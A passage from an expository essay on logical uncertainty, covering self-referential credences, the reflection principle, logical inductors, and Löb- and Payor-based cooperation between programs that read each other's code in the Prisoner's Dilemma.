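Theorems support the first two. The third is still mostly a list of requirements, but it comes closest to how a mathematician would judge a single conjecture, because it can use a new argument as soon as someone finds it.

Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can lose all its force because of a later discovery, as the case n = 3 shows. Christiano and colleagues say that their percentages cover only chance, and leave out the possibility that someone has missed a connection. A reasoner should therefore not use an estimate of 100% as a credence for betting.

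To get a credence from a heuristic argument, the reasoner also needs to know how often such arguments fail. Suppose an argument gives a conjecture a probability of 99.99%, but 2% of similar arguments miss something decisive, and half the conjectures in those cases are true. The credence should be 0.98 × 0.9999 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 0.99. Nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the 2% failure rate, which the argument doesn't supply.

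The reasoner could estimate that figure from experience. Christiano and colleagues note that a logical inductor wouldn't recognise a good heuristic argument at first, but would learn to rely on such arguments if predictions based on them kept turning out well. They also estimate that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures on Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, though this doesn't measure how often such arguments reach the right conclusion.

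They hope for something closer to proof. For some quantities, such as the number of prime pairs x and x + 2 below 2²⁵⁶, any large change to the current estimate would astonish number theorists. Given an argument for that estimate, a good estimator should stay close to the estimate whatever further arguments are added. An argument with this stability would support its conclusion in a way that a program could check. The first argument about n = 3 would fail this test, because the formula for generating solutions overturns it. But nobody has found an estimator that applies the test reliably to a wide range of arguments.

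Mathematicians may refuse to accept even very strong evidence in place of proof. Nikita Gladkov, Igor Pak and Aleksandr Zimin used a neural network to look for a counterexample to the bunkbed conjecture, which concerns random paths through networks with two identical layers. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), they realised that they could be more than 99.99% sure of any counterexample it produced, but that no prestigious journal would count this as a proof. Someone who only had to bet on the conjecture could have acted on that level of confidence. The three mathematicians gave up the search and later refuted the conjecture with a theoretical argument.

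## Can a reasoner have graded beliefs about its own beliefs?

To turn a heuristic estimate into a credence, a reasoner has to judge how reliable its own estimates are, so it needs credences about its own credences. These can lead to contradictions much like the Liar paradox, even in a language without the word "true".

### A statement about its own probability

The statement "you assign this statement a probability below 30%" is true if you disbelieve it and false if you believe it.

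We can make this precise by extending the language of arithmetic with a symbol P for the reasoner's credences. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence W equivalent to "P(W) < 0.3". Suppose the reasoner is coherent and knows its own credences exactly, so it is certain of every true comparison between a credence and a fraction.

- If P(W) is below 0.3, the reasoner is certain that it is. It is then certain of W, so P(W) is 1.
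- If P(W) is 0.3 or more, the reasoner is certain of that too. It is then certain that W is false, so P(W) is 0.

Both cases are contradictory, so no coherent reasoner can know all its own credences exactly. The philosopher Michael Caie used this kind of argument in 2013 to question whether credences must obey the laws of probability.

One could instead ban sentences like W, but Campbell-Moore argues in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) that the usual bans exclude too much. These bans make it hard to express "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure of something", which generalises over everything Billy might believe. Self-reference can also happen by accident. Suppose Smith, a candidate for prime minister, announces that he has little confidence in anything the eventual winner says today. If Smith wins, his announcement is also about itself.

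Another option is to give up some self-knowledge. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, study a system that keeps classical logic and gives probability 1 to everything it proves, including theorems about the probability function P. They show that the system becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom "if P(A) = 1, then the reasoner is certain that P(A) = 1". Let L be a sentence equivalent to "P(L) is not 1", and suppose P(L) is 1. By the axiom, the reasoner is certain that P(L) is 1, and so certain that L is false, which contradicts the supposition. So P(L) is not 1. But this proves L, so the system must also give L probability 1, which is a contradiction. The converse axiom, that a reasoner who is certain that P(A) = 1 is certain of A, can be added without contradiction.

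### Knowing a credence to any number of decimal places

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to keep nearly all self-knowledge in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Their *reflection principle* covers every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

P is the reasoner's actual credence when it appears outside the quotation marks, and the reasoner's symbol for its own credences when it appears inside them. A reasoner with a credence of 0.62 in A is certain that this credence lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and even between 0.6199 and 0.6201, but it need not be certain that the credence is exactly 0.62.

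The principle implies that P(W) is 0.3. If P(W) were 0.2, it would lie strictly between −1 and 0.3, so the reasoner would be certain of W and P(W) would be 1, a contradiction. If P(W) were 0.4, the reasoner would be certain that it was above 0.3, so P(W) would be 0, which is also a contradiction. Every other value except 0.3 is ruled out in the same way. No interval that ends at 0.3 has 0.3 strictly inside it, so when P(W) is 0.3 the principle doesn't make the reasoner certain whether W is true.

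| Claim | Is it true? | Reasoner's credence |
|---|---|---|
| P(W) < 0.2999 | no | 0 |
| P(W) < 0.3 (equivalent to W) | no | 0.3 |
| P(W) < 0.3001 | yes | 1 |

The reasoner thinks there is a 30% chance that its credence in W is very slightly below 0.3, and a 70% chance that it is 0.3 or very slightly above. If the principle also covered intervals that include their endpoints, the reasoner would be certain that P(W) is at least 0.3, and the contradiction would return. Programmers accept a similar limit when they avoid testing rounded decimals for exact equality.

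The four worked on this at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, because a language that can't contain its own truth predicate can still contain its own "subjective probability" function. Tarski's theorem still stands, because that function doesn't pick out the true sentences. For example, W is false but has a credence of 0.3.

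### Why such credences exist

The proof first separates the credences a reasoner has from the credences it thinks it has. Let Q be any coherent credences that give the axioms probability 1. Call a coherent reasoner *accurate about Q* if it is certain of the axioms, and also certain of "a < P(A) < b" whenever Q(A) lies strictly between a and b. The goal is to find a coherent reasoner that is accurate about its own credences.

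For W alone, we can draw a graph with Q(W) on the horizontal axis and the credences in W that an accurate reasoner could have on the vertical axis. The only possible credence is 1 when Q(W) is below 0.3 and 0 when it is above 0.3. When Q(W) is exactly 0.3, every credence from 0 to 1 is possible, so the graph has a vertical segment there. This segment crosses the diagonal, where the credence equals Q(W). With exact self-knowledge, the graph would have no vertical segment and would jump from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal.

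To handle all sentences at once, the proof treats a set of credences as a point in a cube with one dimension for each sentence. It then uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a relative of Brouwer's for rules that assign each point a set of points instead of a single one. Here the rule assigns to Q all the credences that are accurate about Q. The theorem guarantees that some point belongs to its own set, provided three conditions hold:

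- Every set has a member. Take a model of the axioms, let the symbol P stand for Q in it, and give probability 1 to whatever is then true.
- Averaging two members of a set gives another member. If two reasoners are both certain of a claim, so is their average.
- Membership survives limits. Suppose Q₁, Q₂ and so on approach Q, while R₁, R₂ and so on approach R, and each Rₙ is accurate about Qₙ. If Q(A) lies strictly between a and b, so does Qₙ(A) for all large n. Those Rₙ are therefore certain of "a < P(A) < b", and so is R.

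The last step depends on the strict inequalities. If Qₙ(W) approached 0.3 from below, no Rₙ would have to be certain that P(W) is at least 0.3, but a principle that included endpoints would require R to be certain of it.

Kakutani's theorem shows that these credences exist but does not give a way to find them. No program could compute them, because they are coherent and give every theorem of PA probability 1.

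### How this differs from degrees of truth

Łukasiewicz logic deals with the Liar in a similar way, replacing two values with a continuum and using a fixed-point theorem to find the right value. The Liar has a truth value of ½, just as a reasoner assigns credence ½ to a sentence S equivalent to "P(S) < ½", although a truth value belongs to the sentence rather than to a reasoner.

| | Liar in Łukasiewicz logic | S under the reflection principle |
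|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence true? | half true | false, because P(S) is exactly ½ |
| Value of "the sentence or its negation" | ½ (weak "or") | 1 |
| Exact comparison with ½ | the language can't express it | the language can express it, but the reasoner is unsure of the answer |

The reflection principle therefore leaves classical logic alone and limits only what the reasoner knows about itself.

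### Certain that there is an exception, but not which one

Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1", where P(G) is the reasoner's degree of belief in G. If P(G) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of this, and so certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. This is a contradiction, so P(G) is 1 and G is false.

The reasoner, however, is certain of G, so it is certain that its credence in G is below 1. By the reflection principle, for each fraction less than 1, it is also certain that this credence is above that fraction. It is thus certain that P(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n for some n, but gives this probability 0 for each particular n. Campbell-Moore notes that this is a bad failure of Gaifman's condition. Other limit-computable credences also violate the condition, but they need only give a general claim probability below 1 when each of its instances has probability 1. Here the reasoner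 gives probability 0 to the general claim that P(G) > 1 − 1/n for every n, although it is certain of each instance.

Restall's sentence needed a truth value infinitesimally below 1, and a similar difficulty arises here because the reasoner believes that its credence is infinitesimally below 1. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that any coherent credences obeying the reflection principle give probability 0 to models with only the ordinary numbers. It also shows that we can place the probability on these models if probabilities no longer have to add up over infinitely many sets. This doesn't change the credence in any single sentence, so the reasoner's beliefs about G are as strange as before.

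This kind of mistake could matter in practice. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* discusses the *procrastination paradox*, in which each of an endless series of agents wants a button to be pressed eventually but trusts the next agent to see to it, so nobody ever presses it. A reasoner that violates Gaifman's condition could be certain that someone will press the button, while giving probability 0 to it being pressed on any particular day.

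The reasoner also can't believe that it obeys the reflection principle. If it did, it could repeat the argument about G, conclude that P(G) is 1, and infer that G is false. Even a 1% credence that it is coherent and obeys the principle would therefore require at least a 1% credence in "not G", but P(G) is 1. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a result of this kind. The goal of the research behind it was to build a system that would come to trust itself by repeatedly conditioning on its own reflection principle, which can't work if the principle has probability 0.

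### Ranges and random answers

Campbell-Moore avoids these problems by allowing some sentences to have a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The method uses a set of weighted possible worlds and evaluates sentences in rounds, extending Kripke's approach to truth. The first round covers sentences that don't mention truth or probability, the next covers claims about the truth or probability of those sentences, and so on. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, and A is so far true in one, false in another, and undecided in the third. The probability of A then ranges from ⅓ to ⅔, so "P(A) is at least 0.3" is true, "P(A) is at least 0.7" is false, and "P(A) is at least 0.5" is still undecided.

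If the process starts with no verdicts, W never gets one, and its probability is the whole range from 0 to 1. Campbell-Moore then uses a truth predicate to restate self-knowledge as the condition that if "P(A) is at least a" is true, the reasoner is certain of it. W causes no contradiction, because the predicate applies neither to "P(W) is at least 0.3" nor to its negation. Every world has the ordinary numbers, and a version of Gaifman's condition for ranges holds if the weights add up properly over infinitely many worlds.

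This method constrains W much less than the reflection principle does. Even "W or not W" has a range from 0 to 1. It also doesn't help with uncertainty about arithmetic, because a sentence of plain arithmetic has the same truth value in every world and therefore has probability 0 or 1. Cieśliński and colleagues adopt an axiom with the same effect.

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) instead uses an *oracle* that can answer at random. Programs can ask this imaginary device whether the probability that some program returns 1 is greater than a given number. Suppose a program asks whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than ½, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer would be wrong if the oracle always gave it. But if the oracle gives each answer at random half the time, the program returns 1 with probability ½. The oracle may give either answer when the probability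 equals the threshold, so neither answer is a mistake.

### What a market learns about its own prices

Logical inductors achieve approximate self-knowledge with prices that a program can calculate. Let A₁, A₂, … be sentences that a program can list efficiently. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the price of Aₙ on day n is between a and b, and not too close to either, then the price that day of the sentence "Aₙ costs between a and b on day n" approaches $1 as n grows. If the price of Aₙ is clearly outside the interval, the price of that sentence approaches $0. The margin that counts as "too close" can shrink towards 0 as n grows.

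Traders enforce this because their strategies can use the current day's prices. If Aₙ costs 62 cents, but a share of the claim that it costs between 60 and 70 cents sells for only 40 cents, a trader can buy that share, which will be worth a dollar once the deductive process has worked out that day's prices. On any single day, though, the market's prices may not yet reflect how a claim about a price relates to the price itself.

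Now let Xₙ be equivalent to "Xₙ costs less than 80 cents on day n". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Xₙ on day n approaches 80 cents:

- If the price were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, Xₙ would be true on each of them. A trader who bought a share each time would gain more than 21 cents per share.
- If the price were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, Xₙ would be false on each of them. A trader who sold a share each time would gain more than 81 cents per share.

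The same argument works for any smaller margin. Acceptable prices exist even for these sentences, because trading strategies must be continuous.

Every price is a definite fraction, so each Xₙ is either true or false, and anyone with enough time can calculate which. But the price on day n is so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can reliably predict whether it will be above or below. To these traders, the price seems about 80% likely to be just below 80 cents, so 80 cents is a fair price. As n grows, the proportion of true sentences among X₁ to Xₙ keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a brain scanner asking how likely it is that your credence in this very claim will be below 80% at 10 o'clock tomorrow. If you grew more confident either way, you would have a reason to change your mind, so your credence would end up very close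 to 80%.

### Trusting later prices

A logical inductor also learns to keep its current prices close to the prices it expects in the future. Suppose it assigns equal probability to A costing 90 cents or 30 cents next month. The expected price is 60 cents, so A should cost about 60 cents today. If A cost only 50 cents, a trader could buy a share and sell, for 60 cents, a promise to pay next month whatever A then costs. (The trader can build this promise from shares in claims about the later price.) Next month, selling the share would raise exactly the amount owed, leaving a profit of 10 cents.

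Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result, which they call *self-trust*. Roughly, today's price for A, conditional on A's later price being above 95 cents, is at least about 95 cents, even if A's unconditional price today is low. The reasoner therefore treats a high future price as a sign that it will have found good reasons to believe A.

Such trust would be a mistake for some self-referential sentences. Let Y be equivalent to "Y will cost less than 50 cents next month". Y is false if it costs 50 cents or more next month, so its price today, conditional on that, should be close to 0. The theorem allows for this by replacing the sharp condition "the later price is above 50 cents" with a gradual one, whose weight rises from zero at 50 cents to full slightly above it. If next month's price for Y exceeds 50 cents at all, it will be by so little that the gradual condition gives it almost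 no weight. Today's price for Y is therefore close to 0 conditional on Y costing exactly 50 cents next month, but about 50 cents conditional on Y costing extremely close to 50 cents.

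## Can a program act on graded confidence instead of waiting for a proof?

Levine's request for graded confidence arose from a problem about programs that can read each other's code. Two programs play a *Prisoner's Dilemma* once, each choosing to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the first program's listed first:

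| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a program one point more than cooperating, whatever the other program does. Two programs that ignore each other's code therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that access to the code changes this. A program can cooperate if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies then cooperate, and someone who replaces one copy with a different program gets at most 1. But adding a comment to one copy's code ends the cooperation.

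### Cooperation by proof

Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues found a sturdier program, *FairBot*, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot looks for a PA proof that its opponent will cooperate, then cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. This is an idealisation, since no real program can finish an endless search. As long as PA proves only true statements about what programs do, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with one that defects.

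When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. In fact the two programs cooperate, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. *Löb's theorem* states that if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", then PA proves φ. The argument for cooperation is short:

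1. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If φ had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate. PA can verify this from the code, so it proves "if φ is provable, then φ".
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". This is Curry's paradoxical sentence with "provable" in place of "true". Suppose ψ is provable. PA can check the proof, so "ψ is provable" is provable too, and together they give a proof of φ. Then φ holds by the theorem's assumption. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if ψ is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ. Since ψ now has a proof, φ follows.

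### How large must the budget be?

Critch's FairBotₖ searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates, and defects if it finds none. A proof about this search can itself take fewer than k symbols when k is large, because a single general argument covers every k, and applying it to a particular k mainly adds the symbols needed to write k down. For k = 10¹⁰⁰, that is only 333 binary digits.

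Löb's argument also involves proving in PA that a proof exists, which adds symbols to the argument. Critch's bounded version of the theorem therefore requires the budget to grow faster than the length needed to confirm proofs whose own length is proportional to log k. Under this condition, two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate whenever k is above some threshold. With some further conditions, the result extends to programs with different code and different budgets, provided each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

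Nobody knows how high the threshold is. Levine asks how many symbols the shortest proof of φ might need if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" in k symbols. Given a polynomial bound with explicit constants, programmers would know what budget to allow. Levine also reports that an AI system found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem, and that Critch corrected one of its assumptions in July 2026. To calculate the threshold, someone still has to choose a specific proof system and encoding, and show that the system itself can prove that the budget outgrows what the proof requires. As a first step, Levine suggests picking two programs and a weak system and tabulating the smallest k at which the programs cooperate.

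In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved the cooperation result in Lean for a version of PA with two extra symbols for the actions. Their theorem covers every sufficiently large k but doesn't give a value of k that is large enough. In their earlier workshop paper, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, an automated pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 theorems about how nine such programs play each other.

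Requiring a proof may keep a program from acting on an obvious fact. In one unresolved match, FairBotₖ faces an opponent that cooperates with everyone except one particular program, which isn't FairBotₖ. The opponent searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it is facing that program, finds none, and cooperates. Anyone who reads the code can see that this will happen, but FairBotₖ has to prove, within k symbols, that a search through proofs of up to k symbols fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof would yield another, of about k symbols, that the system has no contradiction of about that length. The shortest proofs of such consistency claims grow almost in proportion to k, but they might need 10k symbols instead of k, so nobody knows whether FairBotₖ cooperates with this opponent. A program that could act on a high credence that its opponent will cooperate wouldn't need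 the proof.

### Why Löb's theorem fails for credences

Suppose a *threshold program* cooperates if its credence that its opponent will cooperate is above 0.9. When two copies with the same credences meet, they may both be certain that the other will cooperate, and so cooperate, or both be certain that the other will defect, and so defect. Both outcomes are stable, the credences are accurate in each, and the reflection principle allows both. Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection between two FairBots, but the theorem has no counterpart for credences.

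The table shows why. Here "believe" means "have a credence above 0.9". All four rules hold when "believe" means "prove in PA".

| Rule | Does it hold for credences? | Which argument uses it? |
|---|---|---|
| If s is a theorem, the reasoner believes s | yes, if theorems get credence 1 | Löb and Payor |
| If "if a then b" is a theorem, a reasoner who believes a believes b | yes, if b is always at least as probable as a | Löb and Payor |
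| A reasoner who believes a and "if a then b" believes b | no | Löb |
| A reasoner who believes s believes that it believes s | not as a law it can prove | Löb |

Credences of 0.91 in a and in "if a then b" guarantee a credence of only 0.82 in b, which is below the 0.9 threshold. The last rule leads to a contradiction if the reasoner can prove that rule. The argument adapts the one Cieśliński and colleagues use for certainty, using a sentence equivalent to "the reasoner's credence in this sentence is at most 0.9".

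Abram Demski gives a more intuitive reason in *Comparing Payor & Löb*. By Löb's theorem, PA cannot prove that its proofs of φ are reliable unless it also proves φ. But people can be confident that their opinion about a claim is accurate while thinking the claim very unlikely.

### Payor's lemma

*Payor's lemma* needs only the first two rules to establish cooperation. It states that if a theory proves that x holds whenever "if x is provable, then x" is provable, then the theory proves x. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch takes x to be "everyone in the group cooperates". "If x is provable, then x" then means that the group is trustworthy, because it will cooperate if it verifies that it will. The lemma applies if each member cooperates once they verify that the group is trustworthy.

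Let T be the sentence "if x is provable, then x". The assumption is that the theory proves "if T is provable, then x". The proof needs no self-referential sentence:

1. "If x, then T" is a theorem, because T is true whenever x is.
2. So "if x is provable, then T is provable" is also a theorem.
3. Combined with the assumption, this gives "if x is provable, then x", which is T.
4. Since T now has a proof, the theory can prove that T is provable.
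5. By the assumption, x follows.

Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* replaces "provable" with "has credence above c", for any fixed c between 0 and 1. The proof still works if the theory assigns credence 1 to every theorem and, whenever A provably implies B, assigns B at least as much credence as A.

*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (Kumar, 2023) applies this to groups whose members have different levels of caution. Suppose three programs have thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let T now be "if the credence in E is above 0.9, then E". Each program cooperates if the credence in T is above its own threshold. A credence above 0.9 in T is therefore enough for all three to cooperate, and the lemma then proves E. The argument assumes that the three programs have the same credences, which might not be true of real programs.

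In the comments, a reader considered programs that are likely, but not certain, to cooperate when their condition holds. If each of the three is then more than 90% likely to cooperate, the chance that all three do is above 70%. Demski noted that the theory then proves only that the credence in cooperation is high, and that whether the programs actually cooperate depends on how good their credences are.

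It is less clear which reasoners could have suitable credences. Kumar argued that credences obeying the reflection principle qualify, but assumed that every sentence with credence 1 is provable. Demski pointed out that a sentence equivalent to "the credence in this sentence is below 1" has credence 1 under that principle and is false. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused".

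Demski had left open whether the two rules are consistent with the other laws of probability. A simple construction shows that they are. It starts with the ordinary numbers and any credences. At each later stage, a sentence gets credence 1 if it was true at the previous stage and 0 if it was false. Everything the rules prove is true from some stage onwards, so the rules never prove a contradiction.

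The more serious problem is that the first rule requires logical omniscience. Kumar acknowledges that the credences in the post are therefore uncomputable. A logical inductor's prices satisfy the two rules only in the limit, so the lemma doesn't apply to its prices on any given day.

### What happens to the protection against exploitation

Kumar's programs can lose to an opponent that always defects, even if every credence is accurate. Against such an opponent, "everyone cooperates" is refutable, so a program's credence in it is 0. T is then true because its "if" part is false. The program can derive this, so its credence in T is 1 and it cooperates, getting 0 while the defector gets 3.

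The proof-based version doesn't make this mistake, because by Löb's theorem PA could prove "if x is provable, then x" only if it could prove x, and x is false. The credence-based version lacks this protection because Löb's theorem no longer applies. Also requiring a high credence in "everyone cooperates" would stop the program from cooperating with a defector, but mutual defection would then be stable again, as it is for two threshold programs.

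Threshold programs are also vulnerable to errors in credence. Suppose an opponent's code computes the digits of pi at positions n and n+1, and defects if both are 7s. A threshold program without time to compute them has a credence of 0.99 that the opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates. But the opponent's programmer tried about a hundred positions and chose one where both digits are 7s. FairBot would have defected, because a sound proof system can't prove the false statement that the opponent cooperates.

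A credence of 0.99 would be right for a position chosen at random. The threshold program doesn't account for how someone chose this one, and Demski's troll exploits the same flaw. A higher threshold makes the attack require more computation but doesn't prevent it. To get past a threshold of 0.9999, the author could use five 7s in a row and search about 100,000 positions.

Duclaux and colleagues studied a program that assigns probabilities to its possible opponents. It looks for a proof that each one will cooperate, adds up the probabilities of those for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. Each proof is sound, but the actual opponent may be one for which the program found no proof. They conclude that the program is therefore "no longer unexploitable".

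### Logical inductors as players

Logical inductors can form graded beliefs about an opponent without being omniscient. According to *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, a post on the Alignment Forum, inductors of similar strength that play the same game repeatedly converge to *correlated equilibria* of a single round. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator could randomly draw a combination of actions and tell each player its part, and no player would gain by doing something else. The only correlated equilibrium of a single Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, as Critch notes, so these inductors would end up defecting.

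The result depends on how evenly matched the players are. In matching pennies, where one player wins by making the same choice as the other, a much stronger inductor could predict which action the weaker one will prefer. The argument also assumes "no subjective dependencies", roughly that neither player treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. A commenter asked whether this is ever true in a non-trivial case, such as when the players are perfectly symmetric. The assumption seems doubtful for two copies of the same program, which are bound to make the same choice.

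*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) describes agents that repeatedly face decisions, such as bets on digits of pi or games against each other. Roughly, they test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones that accurately predict high rewards. The paper proves a *folk theorem* about what such agents can converge to. Such theorems typically allow any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee on its own, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma would include mutual cooperation.

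A credence that the opponent will cooperate isn't enough to choose an action. Suppose there is a probability q that the opponent will do whatever the program does, and that otherwise it will defect. Cooperating then earns 2q on average and defecting earns 1, so the program should cooperate if q is above ½. But against an opponent that will cooperate regardless, defecting earns 3 and cooperating only 2. The right choice depends on what the opponent would do if the program cooperated and what it would do if the program defected, even though only one of these will happen.

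Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and displaying their answers at the same moment. Neither answer causes the other, but neither FairBot could exploit the other by switching to defection. A FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and it wouldn't find one for a program that defects. Critch concludes that no program can ever defect against a cooperating FairBot, so a player can't choose that outcome. Reasoning about what would happen if one did means supposing something that contradicts a theorem.

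### Betting on a false supposition

Such suppositions caused the earlier problem with the googolth digit of pi, where a reasoner who supposed that the digit had the wrong parity valued a bet at 500 million dollars.

The error is to treat a logical implication as a conditional credence. Let Q be the claim that the digit has the wrong parity, and W the claim that taking the bet wins a billion dollars. In classical logic, "if Q then W" is true whenever Q is false. A reasoner with a credence of 0.5 in Q should therefore have a credence of at least 0.5 in "if Q then W", however unlikely W is. The value of the bet depends instead on the credence in W given Q:

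credence in W given Q = credence in (W and Q) ÷ credence in Q.

The credence in W given Q can't exceed the credence in W divided by the credence in Q. If Q has a credence of at least one half, supposing Q can at most double the credence in W. If W has a credence of one in a trillion, the case in which Q and W are both true adds at most a tenth of a cent to the value of the bet.

The reasoner might still find a derivation of W from Q. But if Q has nothing to do with the prize, the derivation must work by refuting Q, so the reasoner should lower its credence in Q to 0 rather than raise its credence in W. Until it finds such a derivation, it can safely use the conditional credence. For suitable families of questions, Kosoy's optimal estimators can give such credences definite values even in cases where the condition is false.

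This reply is limited because the formula divides by the credence in Q, so it gives no answer once that credence is 0. A reasoner who has computed the digit can no longer use the formula to ask what would follow if the digit had the other parity.

It also doesn't show a program what its own actions would lead to. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, a program must take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and looks for proofs of what it would get in each case. Let S be "if the program takes the five, it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing". If the program found a proof of S, it would take the five. S would then be true, because the program would get 5 dollars, and the part about the ten is automatically true if the program doesn't take it. PA can verify this reasoning, so it proves "if S is provable, then S". By Löb's theorem, which also makes two FairBots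 cooperate, S is provable, and a program that finds the proof takes the five and gets five dollars less than it could have.

Conditional credences don't fully solve the problem. A program that assigns probability 1 to taking the five has no credences conditional on taking the ten. If it leaves a small chance of taking the ten by mistake, those credences describe what happens when it malfunctions, which may differ from what would happen if it chose the ten deliberately.

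### How far would other sentences hold?

People can reason about assumptions they know to be false. For example, they can ask what else would be different if Fermat's last theorem, which has been proved, were false. One proposal is a function that takes such an assumption and gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1 for how far that sentence would still hold. These numbers differ from both degrees of truth and ordinary credences, since someone can be certain of a sentence and still give it a low number under a false assumption.

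If Fermat's last theorem were false, it seems clear that "2 + 2 = 4" should keep a value close to 1 and that a simple rewording of the theorem should get a value close to 0. The value of "Some cube is the sum of two positive cubes" is less clear, because the theorem could fail for cubes or only for some larger exponent. A failure for cubes would require a counterexample, but every candidate breaks some other calculation. For instance, 6³ + 8³ is 728 and 9³ is 729, so making them equal would give 728 = 729, and subtracting 728 gives 0 = 1. The function could divide the weight among many enormous candidates, but the proposal doesn't determine how.

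Logic doesn't supply a rule for working out what would follow from a false assumption, because the assumption and the axioms that refute it together imply every statement. Removing axioms avoids the contradiction but changes too much. Making 2 + 2 equal 5, for example, would require changing almost every other sum, and the result would no longer be the same arithmetic.

Another approach uses only what the reasoner has worked out. Someone who hasn't factorised 3,871 can suppose that it is prime and infer that 3 × 3,871 has exactly two prime factors. The supposition affects only sentences that the reasoner has connected to it, so it doesn't spread to all of arithmetic. But once the reasoner discovers that 3,871 = 7 × 7 × 79, this method no longer allows the supposition. So only someone who doesn't know that Fermat's last theorem is true can use the method to work out what would follow if it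 were false.

The reasoner could go back to the conditional credences it had before learning the theorem, but the answer then depends on how far back it goes. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem would refute the modularity conjecture, a claim about elliptic curves. A mathematician in 1980 who supposed that Fermat's last theorem was false could still have been fairly confident of the modularity conjecture. A mathematician who supposed the same thing in 1990 should have given the conjecture a credence of 0. Both could have been reasoning well, and no general rule determines whose credences to use.

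A program in a Prisoner's Dilemma faces the same choice when it asks what would happen if it defected. Exact copies of it should presumably defect too, as should opponents that predict it by running its code. It is much less clear what to assume about a program that makes decisions in a similar way but has different code. Without a general method for computing the function, a program can't calculate how much less the other would cooperate if it defected.
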